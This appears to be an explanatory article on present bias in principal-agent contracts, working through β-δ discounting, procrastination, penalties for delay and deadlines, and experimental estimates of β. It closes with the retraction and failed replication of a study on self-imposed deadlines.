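# Procrastination, overconsumption and present bias in principal-agent contracts

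## Present bias and the principal-agent contract

Present bias is the tendency to give what happens now extra weight over everything that happens later. A person with present bias puts off a tax return she had meant to finish at the weekend, and spends money she had meant to save. Each time, she abandons her own plan although she has learned nothing new since making it.

Present bias matters for contracts because, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains, one important purpose of a contract is to regulate future actions. An employer or a lender sets terms today for someone who will work or repay later, and who may not behave as she expects to. In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such arrangements, economists long assumed that people carry out their own plans. Kőszegi's *Behavioral Contract Theory* (2014) surveys the work that drops this assumption. In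 almost all of it, only one side has the bias, and the party who writes the contract is fully rational and usually seeks profit.

### Three ways to discount the future

Economists describe impatience with a discount function, D(t), which is the weight a person puts today on a unit of utility (pleasure or discomfort, measured on one scale) arriving t periods from now. The standard choice is exponential discounting, D(t) = δᵗ, with δ slightly below 1. Each extra period of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion, so a person's preference between two dates doesn't change as both come closer.

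Psychologists who worked with animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed a different curve, the hyperbola D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), and researchers such as George Ainslie extended it to people. Under hyperbolic discounting the discount rate is high over short delays and falls as the delay lengthens. Economists mostly use a simpler stand-in, quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ discounting, in which the present counts in full and everything later takes one extra cut, β:

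U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility next period, and so on. Present bias means that β is below 1. When β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting.

Robert Strotz showed in 1956 that people who do not discount exponentially will want to restrict their own later choices. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote down the β-δ form in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next. David Laibson then applied it to conflicts within a single person, in his 1994 dissertation and in a well-known 1997 article, *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. *Golden Eggs* plots the three curves together, and the table uses its parameter values. Its hyperbola is more general and reduces to 1/(1 + kt) when α and γ both equal k.

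| Form | Weight at delay t | Discount rate | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.97) | δᵗ | 1 − δ in every period | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Hyperbolic (α = 100,000, γ = 5,000) | (1 + αt)^(−γ/α) | γ/(1 + αt), which falls with t | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| β-δ (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) | 1 at t = 0, then βδᵗ | 1 − βδ at first, then 1 − δ | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The β-δ row reproduces the main feature of the hyperbolic row, a steep drop at the start followed by a gentle decline. In *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) call 1 − βδ the short-run discount rate and 1 − δ the long-run rate. With these numbers, the short-run rate is about 41 percent and the long-run rate is 1 percent.

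Economists picked the β-δ form largely because it is easy to work with. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) think it is also more psychologically accurate than the hyperbola, because most of the departure from exponential discounting seems to concern the present moment. They point to experiments in which every payoff lies in the future. When these experiments find little deviation from exponential discounting, the result fits β-δ better than the hyperbola. They concede that little evidence directly compares the two. Their case against the exponential form is much stronger. Someone who discounts exponentially and cares just 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow must value utility a year from now at 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, of its value today, and nobody is that impatient.

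All of these formulas apply to utility, but contracts mostly specify payments in money. A worker with enough savings does not much care whether her salary arrives on Friday or Monday, because she can eat the same meals over the weekend either way, but she does care which day she has to write the report. Most contract models therefore count the disutility of effort when the work is done and treat the wage as later consumption, regardless of the exact day of payment.

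### A change of mind on 1 April

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999), which coined the term "present-biased preferences", gives an example that economists often use. A person must do an unpleasant job, either for seven hours on 1 April or for eight hours on 15 April. The paper suggests that virtually everyone asked on 1 February would choose the seven hours. But when 1 April came, most people would be apt to put the work off.

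In this thought experiment, a person chooses between seven hours of work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. No values are given for β and δ, so this example uses β = 0.8 and δ = 1, with each hour of work costing one unit of utility. On 1 February, β reduces both future costs, to 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so she plans to work on 1 April. On 1 April, the seven hours are immediate and count in full, while the eight hours still count as 6.4, so she postpones and works an extra hour. With δ = 1, this reversal happens for any β below 7/8. An exponential discounter compares 7 with 8δ¹⁴ on both days (with δ as a daily factor), so she prefers the same date in April as in February.

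Since the person in February and the person in April want different things, economists treat them as separate players in a game. Each player, called a *self*, controls only one period and does the best she can given what she expects later selves to do.

Agents with the same present bias can differ in how well they predict it. A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts the present bias of her later selves, while a *naive* agent underestimates it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, formalize this by writing β̂ for the value of β that a person expects her later selves to have. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive person has β̂ = 1, and a partly naive person has a β̂ between the two.

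In February the sophisticated person knows that she will not work on 1 April. She would welcome a *commitment*, meaning a restriction or penalty that she accepts now to limit what her later selves will do. The fully naive person sees no use for one, since she is sure that she will work on 1 April anyway. Partial awareness may or may not be enough to foresee the delay. With β̂ = 0.85, a partially aware person expects the delayed work to count as 6.8 on the day, less than 7, so she foresees the delay. With β̂ = 0.9, she expects it to count as 7.2 and wrongly predicts that she will work on 1 April, even though she knows that she has some present bias.

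When a person's selves disagree, economists usually judge outcomes by her *long-run preferences*, which are her preferences with β set to 1, as seen from before any of the choices. By this standard, seven hours is better than eight in the example, and the February self also prefers seven. O'Donoghue and Rabin have argued for this standard, but not all economists accept it.

### A contract that corrects the bias

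In contract theory, the *principal* designs a contract to influence the choices of the *agent*. The usual example is an employer and a worker. If the employer could watch the worker all day, she could reward work and punish shirking. Often she cannot observe the worker's effort and has to base pay on results, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in a 1979 paper, as Social Science Space recounts.

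Present bias adds a difficulty of its own, and it appears even when results reveal effort perfectly. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, uses a small example that makes this clear. A person chooses an effort level e. Effort costs her e²/2 at once and brings a reward of e one period later, and δ is 1. When she plans tomorrow's effort today, both cost and reward lie in the future, so she maximises

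β(−e²/2 + e),

and the best plan is e = 1. When tomorrow comes, the cost is immediate, and she maximises

−e²/2 + βe,

which gives e = β. With β = 0.8 she plans one unit of effort and delivers 0.8.

Her plan is worth 1/2 under her long-run preferences and her actual choice is worth β − β²/2, so the bias reduces her payoff by (1 − β)²/2. This loss is 0.02 when β is 0.8 and 0.125 when β is 0.5. A mild bias does little harm here because she adjusts her effort smoothly. The harm can be far larger when the choice is between doing a job and postponing it again.

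If a principal pays her w for each unit of effort, on the day she maximises −e²/2 + βwe and chooses e = βw. Setting w = 1/β brings her back to e = 1. For β = 0.8 the rate is 1.25 per unit, just enough to offset her discounting the reward by a fifth. This contract corrects the bias through the rate of pay alone and leaves her free to choose her effort, but the principal has to know β to set the rate. At the same rate of 1.25, a worker with β = 0.6 would supply only 0.75, and one with β = 0.9 would supply 1.125, more than is good for her.

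The principal can make up for paying a rate of 1.25 for output worth 1 by taking a fixed deduction F, so that total pay is e/β − F. Because F is the same whatever the agent does, the agent's effort stays at 1. Two conditions that appear in nearly every contract model determine how large F can be.

The *participation constraint* is the condition that the agent expects the contract to be at least as good as refusing it. She signs before the work begins, so every cost and benefit is still in the future, β multiplies all of them alike, and it cancels. If refusing is worth z to her and the contract pays w(e), she signs when

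−e²/2 + w(e) ≥ z,

where e is the effort that she expects to make. The *incentive constraint* is the condition that when the moment comes she prefers the action the contract is built around. By then the cost is immediate, and for every other effort level e′ the contract must satisfy

−e²/2 + βw(e) ≥ −e′²/2 + βw(e′).

Most of what is special about contracts with present-biased agents comes from the gap between these two lines, because the agent signs according to her long-run preferences but works according to her present-biased ones. If she is sophisticated, a contract can correct for this difference. With β = 0.8 and employers competing for workers, F is 0.25. The worker earns 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, the full value of her output, and her net gain is 1/2. This is the *first best*, the efficient outcome with full information.

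A single employer facing a worker whose alternative is worth nothing would like to keep the whole surplus by setting F = 0.75. The worker would sign, because pay of 0.5 just covers her effort cost of 0.5. But on the day of the work she values that pay at only 0.4, so she will leave if she is free to. To keep her, the employer must either hold her to the contract or pay at least 0.625.

### What the agent believes

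The incentive constraint depends on the agent's true β, whatever she believes about it. The participation constraint depends on how much effort she expects to make, which in turn depends on β̂, her belief about β. Her beliefs therefore matter as much as the bias itself, because they determine which contracts she accepts and at what price.

A worker with β = 0.8 has a job that pays 1 per unit of effort, and a rival employer offers 1.25 per unit, less a fixed deduction. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she supplies 0.8 and nets 0.48 in her current job and would supply 1 in the new one, so she accepts any deduction up to 0.27. If she is naive, she expects to supply 1 in the current job and 1.25 in the new one, so she accepts a deduction of up to about 0.28. With that deduction she actually nets about 0.47, slightly less than in her old job. An employer who designs the whole pay schedule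 around her mistake can make the loss much larger.

Suppose that someone offers both workers a contract that keeps the old rate but commits them to one unit of effort, for a charge of 0.01. The sophisticated worker accepts because the commitment is worth 0.02 to her. The naive worker would also benefit, but she declines because she expects to supply one unit without it. She refuses this commitment even though she will overpay for steep incentives.

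This kind of naivety does not seem rare. In an online effort experiment by Fedyk that Laibson describes, participants had an estimated β of 0.82. They judged other people's β fairly accurately, at 0.87, but put their own at 1.03, which amounts to expecting no present bias in themselves.

In a lending example from Kőszegi, the harm comes entirely from the borrower's mistaken beliefs. A consumer with β = 1/2 borrows an amount c from competing lenders who charge no interest, and she repays over two later periods. If she is sophisticated, the lender offers a single repayment plan and she borrows the right amount. If she is naive, the lender offers two. Under the *planned option*, which she expects to take, she pays c/2 in the first period and nothing in the second. Under the *chosen option*, which she ends up taking, she pays nothing in the first period and c in the second. On the first repayment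 date, c/2 now and c later feel equally costly to her, and she puts the payment off. She borrows too much because she expected the loan to cost half of what it does. Even slight naivety has this effect in the example, since the result is the same for any β̂ above 1/2.

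## How one bias produces both delay and excess

In the β-δ model, procrastination and overindulgence come from the same β, which reduces the weight a person gives to whatever comes later. Filling in a tax return is tedious now and beneficial later, so she undervalues the benefit and puts the job off. When she buys a holiday on credit, the pleasure comes first, and she spends too much because she gives too little weight to the bill. Economists call something with costs now and benefits later, such as exercise, an *investment good*, and something with benefits now and costs later a *leisure good*.

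*Doing It Now or Later* centers on the distinction between procrastinating, which is waiting when one should act, and acting when one should wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin made up the word "preproperate" from Latin roots for the second, and later found it in a few very large dictionaries.

### Putting off a job

Suppose an agent loses 10 units of utility on the day she does a job, plus another 2 at a later date for each day she delays. Her β is 0.8 and her δ is 1. Under her long-run preferences, she should do the job at once, for a total loss of 10.

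A naive agent compares 10 for doing the job today with 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 for doing it tomorrow, so she waits, expecting to do it tomorrow. The next day, she can no longer avoid the 2 lost by waiting, so she faces the same comparison and waits again. This repeats every day, and she never does the job unless something forces her to. After 30 days she has lost 60, six times the 10 she would have lost by doing the job on the first day.

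A sophisticated agent would also accept a delay of one day. But she would weigh a two-day delay at 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, which is more than 10, so she waits only if she is sure she will do the job the next day. Suppose the deadline is day 10. On day 9 she would wait, because 9.6 is less than 10. On day 8 she knows this, so waiting would mean a two-day delay, and she would do the job immediately. The same reasoning applies to earlier days, so she would act on any even day and wait on any odd one. Starting on day 1, she does the job on day 2 and loses 2. If the deadline were day 9, the pattern would shift by one day and she would do the job at once.

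The sophisticated agent accepts an extra cost L only if 0.8 × (10 + L) is below 10, so her loss can't exceed 2.5. With a β of 0.99, that limit falls to about 0.1. The naive agent's loss has no such limit, because she decides on each day's delay separately and never adds them up. With a β of 0.99 and a delay cost of only 0.05 a day, she still waits every day. After a year she has lost about 18, nearly twice the cost of the job. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this contrast for cases where no cost or reward can exceed X. As β approaches 1, the sophisticated person's loss approaches zero, while a naive person can lose close to 2X at any β below 1.

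The idea that small daily errors can add up to a large loss goes back to Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991). Akerlof assumed that agents are naive and described the bias in terms of salience, with today's costs seeming larger than they are under the person's true preferences. In the example, today's cost of 10 would feel like 12.5, and she would compare it with 12 tomorrow. Both sides of the earlier comparison are divided by 0.8, so her choice is the same. But this description treats the bias as a kind of illusion, which gives a reason to judge her by her long-run preferences. Akerlof thought that small errors adding up in this way could also help explain substance abuse and inadequate saving.

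O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that learning solves the problem, though they see some merit in the objection that nobody could make the same wrong prediction 30 days running without noticing. People often know that they are too optimistic about finishing projects, and are still too optimistic about the current one.

### Taking a pleasure too often or too soon

Now suppose a pleasure today causes a harm of 10 later. With β = 0.8, she counts the harm as 8 when she decides, so she refuses only pleasures worth less than 8. Under her long-run preferences, she should refuse any worth less than 10, so her excess consumption consists of pleasures worth between 8 and 10. A pleasure worth 9 leaves her worse off by 1 each time, or by 365 over a year if she indulges daily. The day before each one, she would have weighed 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 against 8 and planned to refuse.

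If today's indulgence has no effect on tomorrow's options, the sophisticated agent, who is aware of her bias, indulges as much as the naive one. But she foresees this and may look for a way to restrict herself.

Awareness of the bias starts to matter when a person can have the pleasure only once. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a cinema that shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on four successive Saturdays. In one version, she must skip one film to write a report whose value doesn't depend on when she writes it. In the other, she has a coupon for a single film and can't afford a second. Her β is 1/2 in both.

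| | Best under long-run preferences | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the report | Week 1, misses the film worth 3 | Week 4, misses the film worth 13 | Week 2, misses the film worth 5 |
| Uses the coupon | Week 4, sees the film worth 13 | Week 3, sees the film worth 8 | Week 1, sees the film worth 3 |

The naive person keeps expecting to write the report next week. In week 1 she compares 3 now with half of 5, in week 2 she compares 5 with half of 8, and in week 3 she compares 8 with half of 13. Each time she goes to the cinema. The sophisticated person knows she would go to the cinema in week 3, so she writes the report in week 2.

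With the coupon, the naive person waits for two weeks because she is sure that she will hold out for the best film, which is worth 6.5 to her in advance. In week 3 she gives in and sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated person knows that she would do the same. In week 2, waiting would therefore be worth only half of 8 to her, and she would see the film worth 5. This means that waiting in week 1 is worth only half of 5 to her, so she uses the coupon that week on the worst film of the month.

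In both versions, the sophisticated person is rightly pessimistic about her later selves. This pessimism helps her when it makes giving in today look worse, as with the report, but hurts her when it makes restraint look pointless. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that awareness could therefore help a smoker quit, since she knows she won't do it tomorrow if she puts it off today, but could also lead someone who is certain she will eventually get addicted to start now.

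The rule for pleasures holds less strictly than the coupon example suggests. Take three films worth 6, 11 and 21, again with β = 1/2. With one coupon, the sophisticated person sees the first film. With two coupons, she skips the first film so that she has only two weeks left in which to use them, and she sees the best two. The naive person sees the first two. Sophistication can also protect someone from a later temptation whose delayed harm is very large. O'Donoghue and Rabin guess that awareness helps more often than it hurts, even with addiction, though no general principle guarantees this.

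Sophisticated people can also act too early on an unpleasant task. In another of the paper's examples, someone can write an essay on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and Saturday is best. She knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes a worse essay on Friday. An employer who saw only the Friday essay would be unlikely to suspect her of present bias.

### Why late work does not reveal β

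A person without present bias (β = 1) may also finish a task at the last minute. Some days are busier than others, so she may wait because tomorrow could be a better day for the job. The option to wait is worth less as the deadline approaches and fewer days remain. It is therefore a mistake to infer present bias from last-minute completion alone, as researchers have done with people who choose a health plan close to the deadline.

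Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, model a task whose net benefit varies randomly from day to day, always with the same distribution. They show that, for any β and β̂, the chance that someone does the task on a given day, if she has not already done it, never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, for any completion pattern in which this chance never falls, and for almost any β and δ, some distribution of daily benefits produces exactly that pattern. This holds for sophisticated agents and for fully naive ones. Completion times alone therefore carry no information about β.

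One of their examples is a parking fine that a person must pay within 30 days. They compare a person without present bias to a sophisticated person whose β is 0.8 and whose costs of paying follow a somewhat different distribution. If they have not paid before the last day, each pays that day with a probability of just above 73 percent. The two probabilities differ by at most 0.5 percent on any day.

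A researcher can estimate β by assuming a particular distribution of benefits, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. Heidhues and Strack took an agent with β = 1, five periods to finish, and benefits drawn from a uniform distribution. They then estimated β under four other common distributions, using the correct mean, variance and δ. The estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.82. Some of the wrong models fitted almost perfectly, so a researcher could not have detected the error from the fit.

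The range of possible values narrows if the researcher also knows what the person would pay, in each period, to keep her chance of doing the task later. In the same example, the researcher still learns almost nothing about β from five periods of such data, but can estimate it well from twenty if δ is already known. Principals rarely have this information. An employer who sees reports arrive on the last afternoon can't tell whether the workers have present bias or just had busy weeks.

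### Measuring β with work and with money

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by asking the same person about the same work twice, once in advance and once when the work is due. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks and analysed the choices of 80. The participants did tedious work, copying blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris. In week 1 they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, at various exchange rates between the two weeks. In week 2 they divided them again. The computer then picked one of these decisions at random, and the participant had to carry it out. Everyone who finished got $100 in week 7, so the choices affected only when people worked. Everyone also had to do a minimum amount on each date, so nobody could avoid the bother of logging in.

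In week 1 the participants assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to week 2. When week 2 came, they assigned 24.12. Augenblick and colleagues estimate a β of 0.888 from these choices.

The same people also divided sums of money between dates. The estimate of β for these choices was 0.974, or 0.988 when the researchers used only the choices with a three-week delay. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 1, which makes sense if the participants, like the worker with savings in the previous section, hardly cared which day they were paid. Money choices are therefore a poor guide to who will put off work, and the correlation between the two measures of β across individuals was −0.05.

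Researchers still disagree about how much present bias people show over money. *How Soon Is Now?* points out that many experiments slightly delay even the "immediate" payment so that it is as much trouble to collect as the later one. In that paper's experiment, β for money was between 0.902 and 0.924, but only when participants were paid right after the session. Payment delays can't fully explain the disagreement, because Augenblick and colleagues also paid cash on the spot and found very little bias.

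Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that used this method of dividing work or money between dates. Their best guess for the average β is 0.95. The average is about 0.98 or higher for money alone and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. The effort figure comes from only nine studies, and the less precise estimates tend to show more bias, which suggests that researchers report such results selectively. Three ways of correcting for this give a β for effort of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99, the last of which would mean almost no bias. The evidence for present bias in effort is good, but the average size of the bias is less certain than the individual papers suggest.

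A newer experiment suggests that most designs err in the other direction, understating the bias people show when they know they will have to do the work. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. Most designs leave this uncertain, because they carry out only one decision, picked at random from many.

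### Measuring what people expect of themselves

To estimate β̂ as well, researchers ask people to predict their own choices. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) offered 100 participants various wages for transcription work over seven weeks. Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was set for a future date, and the estimated β was 0.83. The gap was similar for every future date, as β-δ discounting assumes. Augenblick and Rabin also compared participants' predictions with their actual choices and found that participants understood only 9 to 18 percent of their present bias. With a β of 0.83, that implies a β̂ of about 0.97 or 0.98.

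People judge others more accurately than themselves, as they did in the online experiment from the previous section, which comes from *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2025). An earlier version of the paper also includes a survey of a class of students, who expected to hand in an assignment earlier than they did but were much more accurate about their classmates.

Some of this confidence may have little to do with discounting. Fedyk's participants who were most naive about themselves compared with others also tended to overestimate how much they would enjoy the task and how much time they would have. Someone who always expects to be less busy next week will put work off even if her β is 1. Gibson and co-authors separated the two explanations by giving people information about their own past choices, and found that the responses fitted optimism and ruled out present bias as the only cause of broken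 plans. They suggest that such information could reduce procrastination, a much simpler remedy than a penalty. Its effect may depend on whether people recognise the bias in their past behaviour, and McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, have registered an experiment to test this.

The most recent estimate of how well people know their own bias is much higher. In an online experiment by Cerrone and co-authors, accepted for publication in May 2026, participants chose 14 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and had predicted that they would choose 10 percent fewer. Cerrone and co-authors argue that earlier researchers mistakenly assumed people are equally aware of their bias over money and over effort, which can distort the estimates.

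Even this much awareness may not stop someone from procrastinating. Suppose the agent with the job costing 10 foresees about 71% of her bias, so that her β is 0.8 and her β̂ is about 0.86. She expects that tomorrow she will count a further day's delay as 0.86 × 12 = 10.3, which is more than 10, and concludes that she will do the job then. So she waits today, and makes the same mistake every day after. To behave like the sophisticated agent, she would need a β̂ below 0.83.

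## Deadlines and penalties for late work

An employer can see when a report arrives, but not how busy the worker was on the days before. In *Incentives for Procrastinators* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin find that the best pay scheme in this situation depends on whether the employer knows how hard the job is.

### Charging for each day of delay

In the model, a worker has one task to complete. Each day she learns her cost of doing it that day, which is high on a busy day and low on a quiet one, and then does it or waits. Costs are independent across days. The employer loses a fixed amount for each day of delay and observes only the completion date, so pay can depend only on that date. The simplest contract is a fixed sum minus a penalty p for each day of delay. The penalty comes out of later pay, so a present-biased worker discounts it by β. As before, δ is 1.

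The aim is to keep the total cost of effort and delay low, which sometimes means waiting for a day when the task costs less. In the paper's second example, the cost of doing the task is equally likely each day to take any value between c and c + 1, and each day of delay costs the employer 1/32. If today's cost is c + y, tomorrow's will be lower with probability y, and when it is lower, the difference averages y/2. Waiting a day therefore saves y²/2 on average, which equals 1/32 when y is 1/4. The efficient rule is to do the task on the first day when it costs less than c + 1/4. Such days come one time in four, so the average delay is three days.

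A time-consistent worker (β = 1) follows this rule voluntarily if the employer charges her a penalty of 1/32 a day. She already bears the cost of the effort, and the penalty makes her bear the cost of delay too. The employer doesn't need to know c, because the right penalty is 1/32 for both easy and hard tasks.

Now take a fully naive worker with β = 1/2. She expects to behave like a time-consistent person from tomorrow on. For such a person, the expected cost of waiting, counting both the penalty and the effort still to come, is c + √(2p). All of that lies in the future, so the naive worker halves it. She does the task today only if it costs less than

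½(c + √(2p)).

With a penalty of 1/32 and c = 0, this cutoff is 1/8, so she works on one day in eight, although she should work on one in four. With c = 1/2, the cutoff is 3/8, but the task always costs more than that, so she never does it.

To correct this, the employer sets her cutoff equal to the efficient one, c + 1/4, and solves for p:

p = (c + 1/2)²/2.

The penalty is 1/8 (four times the true cost of delay) when c = 0 and 1/2 (sixteen times) when c = 1/2. A harder task needs a larger penalty because she halves the whole cost of doing it later, including the part she has to bear no matter how quiet the day is. The formula holds for c up to 1/2. Above that, the efficient penalty is c.

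Too high a penalty is also wasteful. With c = 0, the average total cost is 0.219 under the efficient rule. If the penalty is only 1/32 a day, a naive worker waits too long, and the average cost rises to 0.281. A penalty of 1/8 a day raises it by exactly the same amount for a time-consistent worker, because she works on days when she should have waited.

An employer who knows the distribution of costs can therefore get efficient behaviour from a naive worker, though the worker misjudges what the contract will cost her. With c = 1/2 and a penalty of 1/2, she expects to do the task on the first day and pay nothing, but on average she pays three penalties, or 1.5 in total. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a principal can exploit such mistakes to take money from her.

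### When the employer doesn't know how hard the task is

Often the worker knows whether a task is easy or hard for her and the employer doesn't. This doesn't matter if she is time-consistent, because the right penalty is 1/32 either way. But if she is naive and the employer charges 1/8, the right penalty for c = 0, she never does the task when c is actually 1/2.

The problem is easier to see when a task has only two possible daily costs. Let the average cost be m, with the cost falling to m − k on good days and rising to m + k on bad ones, each equally likely. As long as a day's delay costs the employer less than k, the worker should work on good days and wait on bad ones. Under the penalties that matter here, a naive worker always expects to do the task tomorrow, whatever the day is like. Waiting therefore looks like a cost of p + m, which she discounts by β. She behaves efficiently if

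m − k ≤ β(p + m) < m + k,

which means that p must lie between ((1 − β)m − k)/β and ((1 − β)m + k)/β. The whole range moves up as m rises. If the average costs of two tasks differ by more than 2k/(1 − β), their ranges no longer overlap, and no single penalty works for both.

For example, let β = 1/2 and k = 1, so that the critical difference is 4. An easy task costs 3 or 5, with an average of 4, and a hard one costs 9 or 11, with an average of 10. The penalty needs to be between 2 and 6 for the easy task and between 8 and 12 for the hard one. If the employer charges 5, a worker with the hard task never does it, because she puts it off even on good days. If the employer charges 9, a worker with the easy task does it at once, even on a bad day when she should wait.

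O'Donoghue and Rabin show that in cases like this, the penalty for delay typically rises over time under the second-best contract. The employer can charge 5 a day at first and 9 a day after a deadline. While the penalty is 5, a worker with the easy task waits for a good day and will probably get one. A task still undone at the deadline is probably hard, and the higher penalty gets the worker to do it on a good day.

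The deadline must not be set too late, because a worker with the hard task wastes the entire mild phase. She does not hurry to avoid the penalty of 9, because each day she expects to finish the next day and so never expects to reach the deadline.

Suppose that delay costs the employer 0.05 a day and that the two tasks are equally likely. Each mild day then wastes 0.05 if the task is hard. If it is easy, the loss comes from the chance that every mild day is a bad one, so that the worker reaches the severe phase and stops waiting for a good day. That mistake costs 0.95 on average. After n mild days, the expected loss compared with the first best is

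½ × 0.05n + ½ × 0.95/2ⁿ.

This is 0.475 if penalties are severe from the start. It falls to 0.130 with four days of mild penalties, and rises again as the deadline moves further away.

The best deadline depends on how likely the hard task is. If only one task in ten is hard, the employer should allow seven mild days. Doubling the cost of delay to 0.1 shortens the mild phase to three days. A larger difference between good and bad days makes the deadline later, because waiting for a good day is worth more.

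As long as no constant penalty works for both tasks, β and the tasks' average costs affect the size of the penalties but not the date of the best deadline. With β = 0.6, the mild penalty could be 4 and the severe one 6, but the best deadline would still come after four days. With β = 0.7, a constant penalty of 3 works for both tasks, so the employer needs no deadline.

### Grading weekly work when only the exam matters

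A principal may want to punish delay even when it does the principal no harm. For example, a professor may care only that students know the material by the exam. A time-consistent student needs no incentive other than the exam, because she will study at a convenient time before it. The professor may still want to penalize delay, because a naive student lets convenient times go by.

Suppose a student can study a chapter in either of the last two weeks before the exam, and the effort it takes each week is equally likely to be any value between 1/2 and 3/2. Studying in the last week takes an average effort of 1, so she should study in the first week whenever that takes less than 1. With β = 1/2, she counts next week's average effort as only 1/2. Studying now always takes at least that much, so she waits.

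If the professor gives a weekly grade, and missing it carries a penalty equivalent to 1 for the student, waiting will feel like ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. She then makes the right choice, and her average cost of studying falls from 1 to 7/8. The weekly grade helps her even though the professor has no use for the work.

### Workers who foresee their delay

A sophisticated worker needs a smaller penalty than a naive one, because she knows that waiting today may lead to several more days of waiting. In the example with daily costs between c and c + 1, suppose she expects her later selves to follow the efficient rule. If she waits today, the task will on average cost her c + 1/8 in effort and four penalties, counting today's. She halves this total and compares it with today's cost. The table gives the penalties that lead each worker to the efficient rule.

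| | Time-consistent | Sophisticated, β = 1/2 | Naive, β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, c = 0 | 1/32 | 3/32 | 4/32 |
| Hard task, c = 1/2 | 1/32 | 7/32 | 16/32 |

The sophisticated worker still needs a penalty above the true cost of delay, and a higher one for the harder task, so an employer who can't tell the tasks apart has a similar problem with her. In the version with good and bad days, a single penalty stops working at the same difference in average costs, 2k/(1 − β).

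A worker who foresees her own delays may finish a hard task before the deadline, unlike a naive worker. Suppose the task costs her 9 on a good day and 11 on a bad one, and the penalty is 2.5 a day before the deadline and 5 a day after it. Once the higher penalty begins, finishing will cost her 14 on average, which is 9 in effort and one penalty of 5. On the last day before the deadline, waiting costs 2.5 + 14 = 16.5. This feels like 8.25, which is less than 9, so she waits even if the day is good. The day before, she foresees this, so waiting would cost her 19 in all. That feels like 9.5, so she does the task if the day is good.

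She may also want a deadline as a commitment. Time-consistent people and fully naive people see no need for one, so in theory anyone who chooses a deadline with a penalty has present bias and at least partly knows it. Several experiments have offered people this choice and measured whether the deadlines helped.

### The retracted study of self-imposed deadlines

For more than twenty years, the standard evidence on deadlines came from Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*. They reported that people willingly set deadlines for themselves, and that these deadlines helped, though less than evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*), and its data no longer reliably support the second claim.

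In one of the two main studies, 99 professionals in an executive course at MIT had to write three short papers, with a penalty of 1 percent of the grade for each day late. One section of the course had evenly spaced deadlines, while students in the other chose their own. In the other study, 60 students proofread three texts over three weeks, earning 10 cents for each error they found and losing $1 for each day late. Students with weekly deadlines reportedly made 136.1 corrections on average, compared with 71.1 for those with only a final deadline.

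Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, examined a data file that reproduces these averages. Of the 20 participants with only a final deadline, 18 had found exactly the same number of errors in each of the three texts as another participant. Participants who did well on one text were hardly more likely to do well on the next. People normally round their estimates of how long they worked, but only 11.7 percent of the participants' estimates were round numbers, about what chance would produce. Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had severely tampered with the data or made them up.

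The post *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* found that 13 of the 49 final grades in the class section that chose its own deadlines did not follow from the students' marks. The published paper had reported that students in this section did better if they spread their deadlines out, but this result disappears when the grades are recalculated from the marks.

Wertenbroch asked for the retraction in July. According to Simonsohn and colleagues, he apparently never had access to the data. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that the surviving records were not enough to answer the questions about them.

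### What the replication found

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 participants. They doubled the pay to 20 cents an error and the penalty to $2 a day. They also added a $10 participation fee and held back half of it to cover penalties, so that nobody could owe money. The original instructions no longer existed, so they reconstructed the procedure.

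When participants could set their own deadlines, about nine in ten did so for each text, and the average deadlines fell 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the end. But the deadlines had no detectable effect on the number of errors found, the days late or the money earned. Fewer than half of the participants submitted all three texts, and the results were no different when Hyndman and Bisin looked only at those who did. They had run a nearly identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier and got virtually the same results.

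So many people dropped out that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, though it was very unlikely to miss one as large as the original paper reported. The data are also credible because participants who found many errors in one text found many in the others, and those who reported spending more time found more errors.

### When deadlines lower completion

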